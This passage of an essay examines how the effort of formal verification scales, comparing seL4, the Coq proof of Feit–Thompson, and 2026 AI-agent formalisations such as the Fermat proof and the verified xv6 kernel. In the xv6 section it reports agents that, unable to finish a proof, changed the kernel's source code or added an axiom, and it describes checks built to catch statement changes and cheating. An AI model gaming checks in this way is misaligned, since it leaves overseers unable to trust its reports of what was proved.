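He therefore prefers to compare proofs with specifications. By his count, seL4's specification has 4,900 lines and that of CertiKOS, another verified kernel, has 1,400. CertiKOS has fewer lines of proof per line of code than seL4, about 15, but more per line of specification, 68 compared with 34. Heiser has an obvious interest in seL4 looking good. He warns against reading much into these ratios too, because proof size does not grow in proportion to specification size.

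### Proof length and the size of the statement

His reason comes from a 2015 study by Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, which covers 15,018 lemmas, with about 215,000 lines of Isabelle proof, from six developments. Four were parts of the seL4 verification. The other two were a formal model of a Java-like language and a verified SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true.

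Matichuk (2018) explains in *Automation for Proof Engineering* that the size of a statement is the number of different definitions needed to write it, including the definitions behind those definitions. A one-line claim about seL4 can have a size in the hundreds because it refers to the kernel's whole specification. The size of a proof is its own length plus the length of every lemma it relies on in the same development.

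In all six developments, proof size grew roughly with the square of statement size. For the invariants of seL4's abstract specification, with x as the size of the statement, the best-fitting curve is

lines of proof ≈ 0.0433x² − 4.40x + 100

This gives about 5,300 lines when x is 400 and about 24,300 when x is 800, so doubling the statement makes the proof 4.6 times as long. The curve accounts for 94% of the variation in proof size among these lemmas (R² = 0.94). For the other five developments, R² is between 0.69 and 0.89.

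Those figures make the method look somewhat better than it is. They use an "idealised" statement size, which leaves out any definition that the proof never needed. When all definitions are counted, R² ranges from 0.15 to 0.85. Nobody can compute the idealised size until the proof exists, so it is no use for forecasting the cost of a new project, although Klein and colleagues argue in their 2017 paper that an experienced engineer could remove most irrelevant definitions in advance. The coefficient of x² also differs between developments by a factor of almost 700, so a curve fitted to one is little help in predicting another. The lemmas are also far from independent observations, because the size of a large proof includes the smaller proofs it depends on.

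Even so, it makes sense for proof length to grow with the square of the specification's size. If a program has 10 operations and 10 invariants, and every operation must preserve every invariant, there are 100 facts to prove. With 20 of each, there are 400. Heiser finds the result intuitive for much the same reason. Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014) found in *Productivity for proof engineering* that effort grows in proportion to proof length, which suggests that effort also rises with the square of the specification's size. This inference is tentative because the studies measured specifications differently.

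Splitting a program into independent parts would make it much easier to verify. If the effort of verifying a specification of size S is proportional to S², then the effort for k separate parts of size S/k is proportional to k × (S/k)² = S²/k, so ten parts take a tenth as much effort as one block. Heiser calls this "vastly over-simplified", since real parts interact and somebody must prove that they work together. He also thinks splitting would not work for seL4, where almost everything depends on everything else.

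Suppose a program had a specification ten times as large as seL4's. If it were as entangled as seL4, the square law implies that verifying it would take 100 times as long, or 1,100 person-years instead of 11. If it were ten separate programs of seL4's size, the total would be 110 person-years. Neither number is a forecast, but the gap between them shows that we can't judge from the number of lines alone whether verifying a large program is feasible.

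### A deep theorem and a broad kernel

The table puts the three projects side by side. The Feit–Thompson figures are those of Gonthier's team, except for the headcount, which is Germoni's.

| | Feit–Thompson | seL4 | CompCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 6 years | just over 4 years | not given by Donaldson |
| People | 5–10 | about 20 person-years on the proof, or about 5 people full time | not given by Donaldson |
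| Formal lines | about 150,000 | about 200,000 | 42,000 at first |
| Reusable share | almost 80% of the lines | 9 of 20 person-years | not given by Donaldson |
| Ratio | 4–5 lines per line of text, library excluded | about 19 lines per line of C | about 5 lines per line of compiler |

The teams in the first two columns both spent years building foundations that didn't yet exist, and their proofs were of similar length. Each team also depended on a small group of people with rare skills. Donaldson counts the difficulty of assembling such a group among the main reasons formal verification did not spread.

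Large proofs bring their own problems, whatever the subject. According to Bourke and colleagues, no one person can understand every detail of a proof like seL4's at once. When they wrote, the seL4 proofs had grown to 22,000 lemmas stated by people, and Isabelle took eight hours to check them. Team members kept solving the same problems in slightly different ways, and they restated existing lemmas so often that the team built a tool to warn them. Gonthier's library also needed repeated consolidation.

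The Feit–Thompson and seL4 proofs are very different. The Feit–Thompson theorem can be stated in one sentence, but its proof relies on a long chain of theory. seL4's specification takes thousands of lines, and Matichuk expects that for most software, most of the work is checking each desired property across the whole program rather than "solving any hard problems". ezyang makes the same contrast between a deep proof and "superficial but large" ones.

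Some of this work was harder than the word "superficial" suggests. When seL4 reuses a block of memory, nothing may still refer to the objects that were there. The kernel controls access through capabilities, which are tokens that give permission to use something, and it keeps a tree of which capabilities came from which. Searching all of memory would be too slow, so the kernel only checks whether the block's capability has any descendants in that tree. This check is enough because of several invariants. Any object that refers to others has a capability somewhere. Any capability to an object in the block descends from the block's own capability. If one object refers to another, the second leads back to the first. None of these facts is deep, but the check is safe only if all of them hold everywhere, and the deletion must preserve them all. Most of the effort on invariants went into facts of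 this kind.

The length of a software specification seems to be a rough guide to the work of proving it, whereas a short mathematical statement can require any amount of work. The square law gives some statistical support for this contrast. The 2017 paper by Klein and colleagues reports a survey of about 200 entries in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection of Isabelle proofs. Only about 50 fit a quadratic curve well (R² above 0.7), and software verification was the best-represented subject among the closest fits. Feit–Thompson would surely fit badly, because its statement needs only a handful of definitions.

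A line of broad proof may also take less labour to write. If Germoni's headcount is right and those people worked full time, Gonthier's team produced 2,500 to 5,000 lines per person-year. The seL4 team produced about 10,000, even counting the labour spent on its tools and frameworks. This comparison is weak evidence because the headcount is a guess and the two teams used different proof assistants.

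So the second premise holds for the effort of getting started, but not for how that effort grows. We can infer little from the six years spent on Feit–Thompson about verifying a program with ten times as many features as seL4. The pessimist has better evidence in seL4 itself, where each new feature has to preserve the invariants of all the old ones.

### How far a library carries over

Reuse of proofs about software has worked best when the new proofs concerned the same or similar software. seL4's security proofs took little effort because they concerned the same kernel as the earlier proofs. A proof about another kernel written in C could reuse the team's formal account of C, its theorems about fixed-size machine numbers and its methods for proving refinement. It would still need its own invariants, which took more effort than any other part of the original proof.

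A file system has less in common with seL4. It also uses machine numbers and memory, so some of seL4's frameworks would help, but its developers would also need theorems about how data sits on a disk and what survives if the power fails during a write. Klein and several colleagues have tried to reduce the proof work for file systems in a different way, with a programming language whose compiler generates a proof along with the code, so that people can reason about a simpler description of the program.

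Gonthier's library would help very little in verifying that file system, apart from basic layers such as lists and finite sets. De Moura's claim that a large library of mathematics helps engineers is more plausible for programs whose correctness depends on algebra, including some cryptographic code. For most other programs, the optimist needs libraries of theorems about programs, which a proof in group theory does not produce.

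## The same theorem, and larger ones, formalised by AI agents in 2026

The third premise is that expert effort limits how much people can prove. In 2026 several groups tested this premise by having AI agents write the proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem. An agent here is a language model that works through a long task by reading and editing files and running programs such as Lean.

Nobody had proved the theorem in Lean before the summer of 2026. lean-eval's *Feit–Thompson odd-order theorem*, an entry in a public benchmark of hard formalisation problems, notes that there was "no Lean port" of the Coq proof. Yawara Ishida finished the first Lean proof on 15 July 2026, according to Reservoir's *odd-order* (2026), the project's page in Lean's package index. AI agents wrote nearly all of it. The next day Ishida submitted the proof to the benchmark, whose checker confirmed that it proves the benchmark's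 version of the theorem.

Ishida doesn't say when the work began or what it cost, so we don't know how long the proof took. The repository now holds about 841,000 lines, but much of that is unrelated to Feit–Thompson. After proving the theorem, the agents formalised every numbered result in three textbooks, along with material from other sources. The formalisation of one research paper on a special class of groups takes up 65,000 lines. Work on the textbooks' problems and remarks continues.

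An earlier version of the same Reservoir page reports an audit on 16 July that counted 815 numbered results in the three books and classed 267 as missing or too specialised. A second audit, on 8 August, counted 775 results and found all of them in place. Ishida considers the first audit partly unreliable, but the agents seem to have finished a couple of hundred textbook results in just over three weeks.

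Nie and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the University of Warwick, went further into group theory. Their system, FormaTheoria, produced 994,000 lines of Lean in about seven months. These prove Feit–Thompson and three later theorems, ending with the Bender–Suzuki theorem, which lists the finite simple groups that have a certain kind of subgroup. People supplied three books, and the agents found twelve more sources, which account for about two thirds of the 1,037 pages they used.

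### How the agents divide up the work

FormaTheoria starts from a target theorem in a book. One agent finds the passage, and another translates the statement into Lean and leaves the proof blank. A review agent that has not seen the translator's reasoning compares the result with the book and sends it back if the meaning has changed.

A proving agent then attempts the proof. If the statement is too hard, another agent splits it into smaller lemmas and adds them to a graph that records which statements support which. The system follows one branch of this graph down until it reaches a lemma that the proving agent can handle, then works back up. If a lemma looks false, the system abandons that branch but keeps a record of it so later attempts don't repeat the mistake. The record matters because a language model can hold only a limited amount of text at once. According to Nie and colleagues,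 the longest run lasted more than nine days, and the system had to condense its working history 606 times.

Before the system accepts a proof, a program checks that the project compiles, that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and that no existing statement has changed. Without the last check, an agent could make a theorem easier to prove by changing its statement.

Proofs often need a theorem that the library does not yet contain. The system then suspends the proof, formalises the missing theorem in the same way, and resumes. The library grows as needed, so nobody has to plan all of it in advance.

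Definitions from different books can clash. The Feit–Thompson proof sorts the largest subgroups of the supposed counterexample into five types. Each such subgroup M contains a normal subgroup H, and a complement is a subgroup that shares only the identity with H and generates M together with it. To define the first type, Bender and Glauberman require every complement to satisfy a certain condition, while Peterfalvi requires only one to satisfy it. These are different definitions in Lean, so a theorem about one does not automatically apply to the other. The agents connected them with a lemma showing that if one complement satisfies the condition, they all do. This follows from a standard theorem that any complement can be turned into any other through conjugation by an element of M.

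When a connecting lemma is not enough, a reconciling agent may revise the conflicting definitions or statements while all other work pauses. In the parts that Nie and colleagues audited, this agent changed 284 of 10,417 declarations (named definitions and theorems). Most of the changes were in sections that rely heavily on earlier ones.

The agents needed human help with two errors in the published sources. One was a misprint in the definition of the first type, where both books have M in place of H. The agents repeatedly failed to prove a proposition that depended on this definition, until a person read the proof and spotted the mistake. The other error was in a theorem in a standard German textbook. The agents found counterexamples, and a person worked out the correct statement. Nie and colleagues report no other problems in the literature that needed human help.

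Running agents in parallel saves time but uses more computation. On one of the later theorems, a single proving agent at a time took 51.4 hours, while up to ten at once took 12.3 hours. The parallel run was 4.2 times as fast but used 46% more tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. The speed-up was less than tenfold because some steps must wait for others. Half the declarations behind Bender–Suzuki rest on chains of at most two others in the project, but the longest chain leading to Feit–Thompson has 430 links, and adding agents does not shorten it.

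### Fifteen times as long as the Coq proof

FormaTheoria and Gonthier's team worked from the same two books and kept the books' division into sections, so we can compare the proofs section by section. Nie and colleagues count 626,021 lines of Lean in FormaTheoria's proof and 40,549 lines of Coq in Gonthier's, a ratio of about 15. The ratio is 10 for the sections from Bender and Glauberman and almost 20 for those from Peterfalvi. In individual sections it ranges from 0.2 to 35.

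Some of this gap arises because the 40,549 lines leave out Gonthier's library, roughly another 110,000 lines, which contains group theory that FormaTheoria's agents had to write for themselves. The Lean proof is only about four times as long as the whole Coq development, not counting what it takes from Mathlib. SSReflect, the Coq team's proof language, is also designed for short proofs.

Much of the remaining difference looks like verbosity. In two of the sections where the ratio is highest, the agents bundled the assumptions of theorems together, then wrote many lemmas that only unpack one bundle or convert it into another. Nie and colleagues say that most of these declarations express no mathematical conclusion of their own. In another section, the Lean version has eighty times as many declarations as the Coq version. Gonthier's team put a lot of work into making Coq fill in routine steps,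 whereas the agents could write them out in full. Nobody has measured how much of the Lean code a careful rewrite would remove.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 dozens of agents running on its Claude models wrote the first complete machine-checked proof in 11 days. It has 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

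Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents also duplicated one another's work, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory. The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a Columbia research group's platform that keeps a shared graph of statements. An agent picks an unproved statement and proves it assuming that the statements below it in the graph are true, so it can use theorems that other agents haven't proved yet. Each statement also has a description in ordinary English, which helps agents find existing results.

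The agents greatly overestimated how long some steps would take. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* includes a progress update from the tenth day, in which an agent reports that it took 2 hours and 16 minutes to finish a step another agent had expected to take weeks. It had already proved, for a different purpose, most of what the step required.

The classification of finite simple groups is larger still. It lists all the basic factors into which finite groups break down, and Feit–Thompson is one of its early steps. The original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), from the AI company Axiom Math, reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Most of the errors found in the literature were minor, but the team had to resolve 34 noteworthy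 departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the team proved in a different way.

People did more here than in the Fermat project. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they gave the agents an initial blueprint, and they name 31 contributors. If all 31 worked on every one of the 24 days, they spent about two person-years, compared with Germoni's rough estimate of 30 to 60 for the Coq proof of Feit–Thompson. Our figure excludes building the agents and any work on the blueprint before the 24 days began.

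### Lines per day

The table divides the length of each project by its calendar time. For the Coq project, it includes the library and counts the time from May 2006 to September 2012. Ishida's project is missing because we do not know when it began.

| Project | Lines | Time | Lines per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feit–Thompson in Coq | about 150,000 | 6 years and 4 months | about 64 |
| FormaTheoria | 994,000 | about 7 months | about 4,700 |
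| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 11 days | about 1.2 million |
| Finite simple groups | 43.1 million | 24 days | about 1.8 million |

By this measure, Axiom's agents worked 28,000 times as fast as Gonthier's team. The number is not very meaningful, because an agent that copies a lemma into a second file adds lines but proves nothing new. About 2.5 million lines of the Fermat proof are generated boilerplate.

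Pages of source text are a somewhat better measure. Gonthier's team covered one page of the two books every nine days, and Axiom's agents covered about 625 pages of the literature a day, nearly 6,000 times as fast. But the number of lines needed to formalise a page also varies. One eight-page section of the Feit–Thompson books took FormaTheoria's agents 4,009 lines, and another took 73,314.

Neither rate measures human labour or cost. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates the cost of the Fermat proof at $300,000, based on the six billion tokens the model wrote and a similar model's list price of $50 per million. The article calls this an illustration, because Anthropic used an internal model and pays less than list price for its own computing. The estimate also leaves out the text the model read. In FormaTheoria's test runs, reading accounted for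 more than 99% of all tokens.

Two much smaller projects published their actual spending. According to their page on Reservoir (2026), one spent about $6,300 on 10,445 lines written in 10 days, and the other spent about $15,000 on 5,061 lines written in 35 days. The shorter proof cost more than twice as much, so line count is a poor guide to cost even when AI writes the proof.

### What the agents had to work from

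In all these projects the agents began with proofs that people had written. For Feit–Thompson they had two polished books that Gonthier's team had already checked, so the main argument was known to be correct.

Some of them also had the Coq proof. Ishida kept a copy for the agents to consult because its comments fill in steps that the textbooks skip, but says the agents translated nothing from it. The next solution accepted by the benchmark was a port of the Coq proof, so it is weak evidence that agents can formalise a textbook. FormaTheoria's proof looks more independent. Nie and colleagues say they rebuilt it from the books, and at one point it uses a theorem of Glauberman's where the Coq proof uses one by Puig. It also relies on real analysis, which the Coq proof avoids. Even so, the Coq files have been public for years, and the models may well have seen them in training.

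Mathlib gave all these projects a head start that Gonthier's team did not have, and the Fermat proof also adapts 106 files from two earlier projects by people. Comparing 11 days with six years therefore exaggerates the difference AI made. But the head start was smaller for group theory. Ishida writes that Mathlib lacked much of the theory that Feit–Thompson needs, so the agents had to supply it.

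Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but it cannot check what a company reports about time, cost or human help, and both Anthropic and Axiom benefit from impressive numbers. The Fermat proof itself has had some outside scrutiny. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has a five-year, £1 million grant to formalise the same theorem, compiled Anthropic's code and looked for signs of cheating. About 100 lines were neither definitions nor proofs, and he found they only defined a convenient tactic. He concluded that a trick was extremely unlikely.

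We think this evidence is enough to reject the third premise for mathematics that people have already written out in detail. Experts still chose sources, directed agents and corrected misprints, but they no longer had to write the formal proofs. Lance Fortnow similarly writes on Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, that people no longer need to write Lean code because AI can generate it.

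Software is harder because nobody publishes a textbook proof that a new program is correct, so agents would have to find the argument as well as formalise it. There is some evidence that they can. On 13 August Ishida's project settled a question about the Feit–Thompson argument that had been open in print since 1993, and Lean checked the answer the same day. Axiom's team found a way around the faulty argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Anthropic contrasts the Fermat project with AI work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics. Most of seL4's invariants probably need less ingenuity than any of these, but there are more than 150 of them, and making them fit together is a different kind of difficulty.

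### Whether AI-written proofs make good libraries

The optimistic argument depends on later projects being able to reuse libraries like the one Gonthier's team built. Most of the evidence against AI-written libraries comes from the Fermat proof. About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare its work with Buzzard's human-written project, and published the answer. Because agents had proved each statement in isolation, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files were exact copies of declarations elsewhere, and one basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. Moving to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib meant repairing 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files individually. The proof also establishes its deepest theorems only in the special cases it needs, so a project that needed the general versions would have to prove them itself.

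Buzzard is more positive about whether others can use such proofs. He told Anthropic the project shows that "AI autoformalization artefacts are now robust enough to be built upon". His reason is that the Fermat proof has many layers, each relying on theorems that agents proved earlier. This is good evidence that agents can build on their own work, but weaker evidence that anyone else would want to build on it.

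Agents seem to do better when people ask them for a library. Ishida's agents follow Mathlib's naming and style conventions, and an automatic check enforces the style rules. They have also gone back to theorems they had first proved only in a special case and proved them in the textbooks' full generality. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents 16 million lines of Lean, covering a 7,500-page online reference work on algebraic geometry, as the largest reusable library of formal mathematics. Axiom released the library only on 4 November 2026, so outsiders have had little time to test that claim. Axiom's agents also started from a text that mathematicians had spent two decades organising for reuse, with a permanent label on every result.

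Poor libraries matter less if agents can easily re-prove a missing lemma. This weakens both the optimist's case for reuse and the pessimist's case that every large proof must take years. People who want to read or maintain the proofs still need good libraries, and the expert effort needed to build them remains scarce. None of the Fermat proof can enter Mathlib as it stands. Buzzard, who helps maintain Mathlib, says that it does not currently accept reviews by AI and that its reviewers are reluctant to read AI-written code, most of which is poor. Mathlib already has around 3,000 open submissions. The Tau Ceti Project, another Lean project, lets AI models review contributions against written criteria, though for now people must start each review by hand.

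## An operating system kernel verified with AI agents, and what larger programs would take

xv6 is a small operating system in the style of Unix, which students take apart and modify in courses. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, and no textbook contains a proof that it works. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe how the two of them and their AI agents went from a bare idea to a finished proof in 102 days. It is the best test we know of whether the fall in cost carries over from mathematics to software.

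The xv6 kernel is slightly smaller than seL4 but in several ways harder to verify. The verified version of seL4 runs on one core (an independent processor within a chip), handles interrupts only at a few points, and leaves out devices that write to memory on their own. xv6 runs on eight cores, can handle interrupts in the middle of most tasks, and includes a file system that has to survive power failures. It wasn't designed for verification, and few changes were made to it apart from bug fixes.

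### What the theorem promises

The main theorem is about console output. If a user types `echo hello world`, the only reply the system may print is "hello world" or one of a list of error messages. For this to hold, the kernel has to create a new process, load the right program from disk, give it memory and send its output to the right place. The theorem covers every possible timing of the eight cores and a power failure at any moment.

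The theorem also covers combinations of commands. If a user saves the word "again" in a file with `echo again > f` and restarts the machine, `cat f | grep a` must then print "again", barring errors. Users can also run an unverified program in a sandbox, which stops it from opening or deleting files. The program might print anything, including a fake prompt, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the console until the next restart. It still guarantees that the program cannot corrupt the kernel.

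The proof concerns the 8,725 machine instructions that the compiler produces from xv6's source code, running on a formal model of RISC-V, an open processor design. The proof therefore doesn't rely on the compiler being correct, but it has to account for the compiler's optimizations. For example, xv6 divides by 360 at one point. Because division is slow, the compiler divides by 8 with a shift and then multiplies by a very large number instead of dividing by 45. This works because the processor's arithmetic wraps around at 2⁶⁴. Similarly, in arithmetic that wraps around at 16, multiplying by 11 divides any multiple of 3 by 3, because 3 × 11 = 33, which wraps around to 1. So 12 × 11 = 132, which wraps around to 4.

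Kaashoek and Zeldovich acknowledge two large gaps. The theorem is only a safety property, so a kernel that froze at startup would satisfy it. They ran xv6 in an emulator to check that it does respond. The theorem also does not cover information leaks, so one process might obtain another's secret data. This is a substantial omission, since confidentiality took a lot of work to prove for seL4. The kernel can also halt by design when it runs out of certain resources.

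### How to reason about one core at a time

With several cores, the order of events is hard to control. Suppose two cores each add 1 to a shared counter that holds 5. Each core loads the number, adds 1 and stores the result. If both load 5 before either stores, both store 6, and one of the additions is lost. The steps of two cores taking three steps each can interleave in 20 ways. With eight cores, the number rises to about 370 quadrillion, too many for a proof to cover one by one.

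The proof uses concurrent separation logic, which tracks which core owns each piece of the machine's state. The claim `count ↦ 5` means that the counter holds 5 and that no other core may read or change it. A core that owns the counter can therefore work on it without interference from the other cores.

Cores pass ownership to each other through locks. A lock is a number in memory that is 0 when the lock is free and 1 when a core holds it. In simplified form, this invariant is true at every moment:

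`(lock ↦ 0 ∗ ∃ n. count ↦ n) or lock ↦ 1`

The star joins claims about separate pieces of state. When the lock is free, the invariant owns the counter, whatever the counter's value n. When the lock is 1, some core has taken ownership of the counter.

To take the lock, a core uses an instruction that writes 1 and reads the old value in a single step. If the old value was 1, another core has the lock, and this core tries again. If it was 0, the core's proof gains ownership of the counter, and the invariant stays true because the lock is now 1. The core can then load, add and store as if it were alone. Before the core writes 0 to release the lock, its proof must return that ownership.

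Processors complicate the proof because they keep fetching and running instructions until the power goes off, and the hardware does not define what it means for a function to end. Most specifications are therefore conditional: the machine can run safely forever from the start of a function if it can do so from the point where the function returns. The proof of the calling code establishes that condition.

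A general theorem then combines the proofs about functions, cores and devices into a statement about the whole machine that does not mention ownership. This step catches conflicts that the separate proofs miss. In xv6, kernel messages and ordinary programs wrote to the console under different locks. The proof for each worked by itself, but the two proofs could not be combined because both assumed ownership of the same device. This was a real bug, since both kinds of write could happen at the same moment and overflow the device's buffer.

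### What the two authors did themselves

The finished work has 1.6 million lines of Rocq (formerly Coq). Tools generated about 330,000 of them, and the agents wrote the rest. The researchers did not have to read the proofs, because Rocq's proof kernel checks them. They could also be less strict about the specifications of individual functions, because if two of these conflict, the proof of the main theorem fails.

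Kaashoek and Zeldovich still had to design the proof. They planned the framework in detail and were heavily involved in choosing the layers and what each layer should guarantee. They typed 6,058 prompts totaling about 160,000 words, roughly three times the length of their paper. Half the prompts had 13 words or fewer, such as "finish the consoleintr proof". In the long ones, they mostly told an agent which abstraction to use or rejected one it had proposed.

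The agents' main weakness was in devising abstractions. At first they described every file system operation in terms of the raw contents of the disk, and the specifications grew until the agents could no longer handle them. The researchers made them introduce the ideas of a file record, a directory and a directory tree, and the agents then finished the proofs. The agents were also poor at deciding which part of the kernel should own which data.

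Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas and cases without getting closer to the goal. The authors concluded that they had not understood the problem well enough themselves. They threw the work away and started a new agent with a more precise goal, and in three cases they needed three attempts. Having two other agents review the plan helped with one very difficult proof. After about ten rounds of criticism over a few hours, the original agent finished the proof in two hours.

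Agents sometimes tried to get around a proof they could not finish. In one attempt at a proof about the function that finds a free record on disk for a new file, an agent changed xv6's source code. In another, it added an axiom, a statement assumed without proof. The authors noticed the code change because agents could not alter the official copy of xv6, and an automatic report on the main theorem's axioms revealed the added axiom.

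The function was impossible to prove correct because of a bug elsewhere. When a process deleted a file, it marked the file's record as free shortly before giving up its claim to the record. In between, a second process could take the record for a new file and then delete that file too. Neither process would free the record after that, and it stayed lost until the next restart. This was one of ten bugs the project found in the kernel. The project also found a bug in the search program `grep`, which stopped reading its input when it reached a very long line.

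The authors nearly missed a more serious problem. Late in the project they asked an agent to archive the notes on finished work, and it replied that crash safety was not finished. The theorem assumed that the machine always restarts with a fresh disk, so it was worthless as a claim about surviving crashes. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that the authors had not read in full.

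If both authors worked on all 102 days, they spent 204 person-days, less than one person-year. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. The comparison is rough because the theorems differ, and the xv6 project could build on Iris, a separation logic library that other researchers had developed over more than a decade. Both authors had also published on verified file systems since at least 2015, and few people could have written their prompts. But these differences don't fully explain a twentyfold drop in effort for a harder kernel.

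Subscriptions for the agents cost less than $3,000, not including computer rental. This understates the computing they used, because a subscription is a flat fee. At $50 per million tokens, the list price used in the estimate for the Fermat proof, the 235 million tokens the agents wrote would cost about $12,000. That excludes the tokens they read, which far outnumbered those they wrote.

We therefore think the third premise also fails for software of this size, at least when experts design the proof. Writing proofs is no longer the limiting factor, but working out what each part of the program should guarantee to the others still takes people with rare skills.

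### Lemmas that people had already stated

Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, tested how well an AI agent could write proofs without also having to design them. They took the core of Iris, deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas one at a time, and had the agent prove each lemma again. The agent proved all of them, 79% on the first attempt, in about 380 hours of model time. It also re-proved 217 lemmas about the standard libraries of the programming language Rust. A proof kernel checked every proof, and a separate program blocked commands that skip a proof or assume its conclusion. On collections of mostly easier theorems, earlier AI systems had proved between 12% and 48%.

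The original proofs are public, so the model may have seen them in training. Kan and colleagues respond that the new proofs differ from the originals except in trivial cases. The agent also proved all 72 lemmas they gave it from parts of Iris that nobody had yet moved to Lean.

A more important limitation is that people had written all the statements and arranged them so that each lemma could use earlier ones. This is the design work the agents did badly on xv6. Kan and colleagues have some evidence of how much this work matters. Their agent proved 90% of the 72 Lean lemmas on the first attempt, compared with 76% of the 49 longer Coq lemmas that cover the same material.

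De Moura's Signal Shot project would be a different kind of test, because Signal's code is in everyday use, while xv6 is for teaching. But in April 2026 he offered only a promise, which isn't evidence of how much work the verification would take.

### Larger programs, without a proof kernel

*FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes a system that examined much larger programs, of 11,000 to 143,000 lines, each within two days, and found 522 new bugs. AI coding agents had written these programs, and their developers had already tested them. The largest is more than 20 times the size of the xv6 kernel.

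FM-Agent borrows its structure from Hoare logic, which describes a piece of code C by a triple {P} C {Q}. The triple means that if P is true before C runs, Q is true afterwards. For example, {x > 0} y := x + 1 {y > 1} is a correct triple. If someone proves such a triple for each function, the triples combine into a proof about the whole program. FM-Agent writes P and Q in English. A language model works out what each function should do, partly from how other functions use it, and then checks step by step whether the code does it.

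One of the bugs was in a C compiler written by Claude. A function that recognises C's reserved words rejected any word that did not begin with one of 16 characters, so it missed `nullptr`. A model copied this mistake into the specification when it worked from the function's own code, but not when it worked from the code that calls the function.

No proof kernel checks this reasoning. FM-Agent runs tests to confirm the bugs it suspects, so its bug reports are trustworthy, but nothing confirms that the rest of the program is correct. In a trial by Ding and colleagues, the model correctly predicted the results of small functions in 438 of 444 cases (98.6%). If each step were that reliable and the errors were independent, a 50-step argument would be entirely right only about half the time. FM-Agent also cannot handle concurrent code, which caused much of the difficulty in xv6. It is an impressive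 way to find bugs in large programs, but we do not count it as evidence that anyone can prove such programs correct.

### A million lines of code

Industrial programs often run to millions of lines, far more than any program covered by the proofs discussed here. The proof for xv6 has 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of the kernel, compared with about 19 for seL4. If the xv6 ratio held for larger programs, a program of a million lines would need 240 million lines of proof.

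Kaashoek and Zeldovich averaged about 15,700 lines a day. At that pace, the proof would take 42 years. Axiom's agents produced about 1.8 million lines a day when they formalised the classification of finite simple groups, and at their pace the proof would take about four and a half months. The table shows how these two time estimates change under other assumptions.

| Lines of proof per line of code | Total lines of proof | At xv6's pace | At the pace of the finite simple groups project |
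|---|---|---|---|
| 240, as for all of the xv6 project | 240 million | 42 years | 4½ months |
| 109, counting only lines about the xv6 kernel | 109 million | 19 years | 2 months |
| 19, as for seL4 | 19 million | 3 years | 11 days |
| 240 at xv6's size, with total proof growing as the square of program size | 36 billion | 6,300 years | 55 years |

The ratio of 240 is probably too high for a larger program. It includes tool-generated files and proofs about programs such as `echo`. About 265,000 lines concern the processor, its devices and the general logic, and another project on the same hardware could reuse them. Those lines are only a fifth of what the agents wrote, whereas the library made up almost 80% of Gonthier's proof. Line counts also depend on who writes the proof and in what language. When an agent later moved the whole xv6 proof to Lean, the new version was about half as long.

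The level of the proof matters too. seL4's ratio is for a proof about C code, and such a proof does not have to follow each machine instruction. A team could choose that level for a large program but would then have to trust the compiler or verify it separately.

Neither pace is a good guide for larger programs. The 42-year estimate assumes that two people do everything, with at most eight agent sessions at once. If the program consisted of 150 independent parts of xv6's size, 150 such teams could finish in 102 days. That would take 300 people with the skills of Kaashoek and Zeldovich, and real programs rarely divide into independent parts. The slowest part of their project was changing specifications that other proofs already used, since one change could affect many files. Extra agents help little when they are all waiting for the same decision. The figure of four and a half months comes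 from agents that had published proofs to follow, which a new program lacks.

The last row applies the quadratic relation found in seL4 and other developments. It assumes that the specification grows in proportion to the code and that the new program's parts depend on each other as much as the old one's do. A program 150 times as large then needs about 22,500 times as much proof. We doubt anyone planning to verify a million-line program would build it that way, but existing programs were not built to be verified. The estimates range from 11 days to 6,300 years, and they depend more on how the program divides into parts than on how fast the agents work.

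### Which problems of scale AI eases

Donaldson worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years, then turned to testing because he could not make them scale. He divides the difficulty into four problems: scaling proofs, algorithms, tools and teams. He is most confident that AI helps with proofs. People find it hard to find a long proof or the right invariant, but a program can easily check one, so an AI that is often wrong can keep guessing until a guess passes the check.

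Donaldson doubts that AI changes much for algorithms that verify programs without being given a proof by a person or an AI. Many of them explore the states a program can reach, and the number of states grows quickly. Ten components with ten states each have ten billion combinations. A language model cannot reduce that number, though he thinks it could help with tasks such as repairing a verification that stops working after a harmless edit. The xv6 proof avoids this problem because it covers all states at once.

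Researchers often build tools for simplified languages, but real code is full of macros, assembly and odd build systems. Extending a tool to cover these takes much less work with AI, and Donaldson says researchers no longer have much of an excuse for not doing so. He leaves open whether AI will also produce tools that are good enough to last.

He thinks AI could help teams in two ways. It can repair proofs when code changes, which makes it easier for many people to work on the same program, and it lets people use a proof assistant with less training. He had never used Lean before he proved a sizeable theorem in it with AI's help. But he also expects that people will ask a model whenever they get stuck and so learn less, leaving fewer with deep expertise. That would be a serious problem if large proofs continue to need the kind of design work that Kaashoek and Zeldovich did for xv6.

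## Writing down what is to be proved

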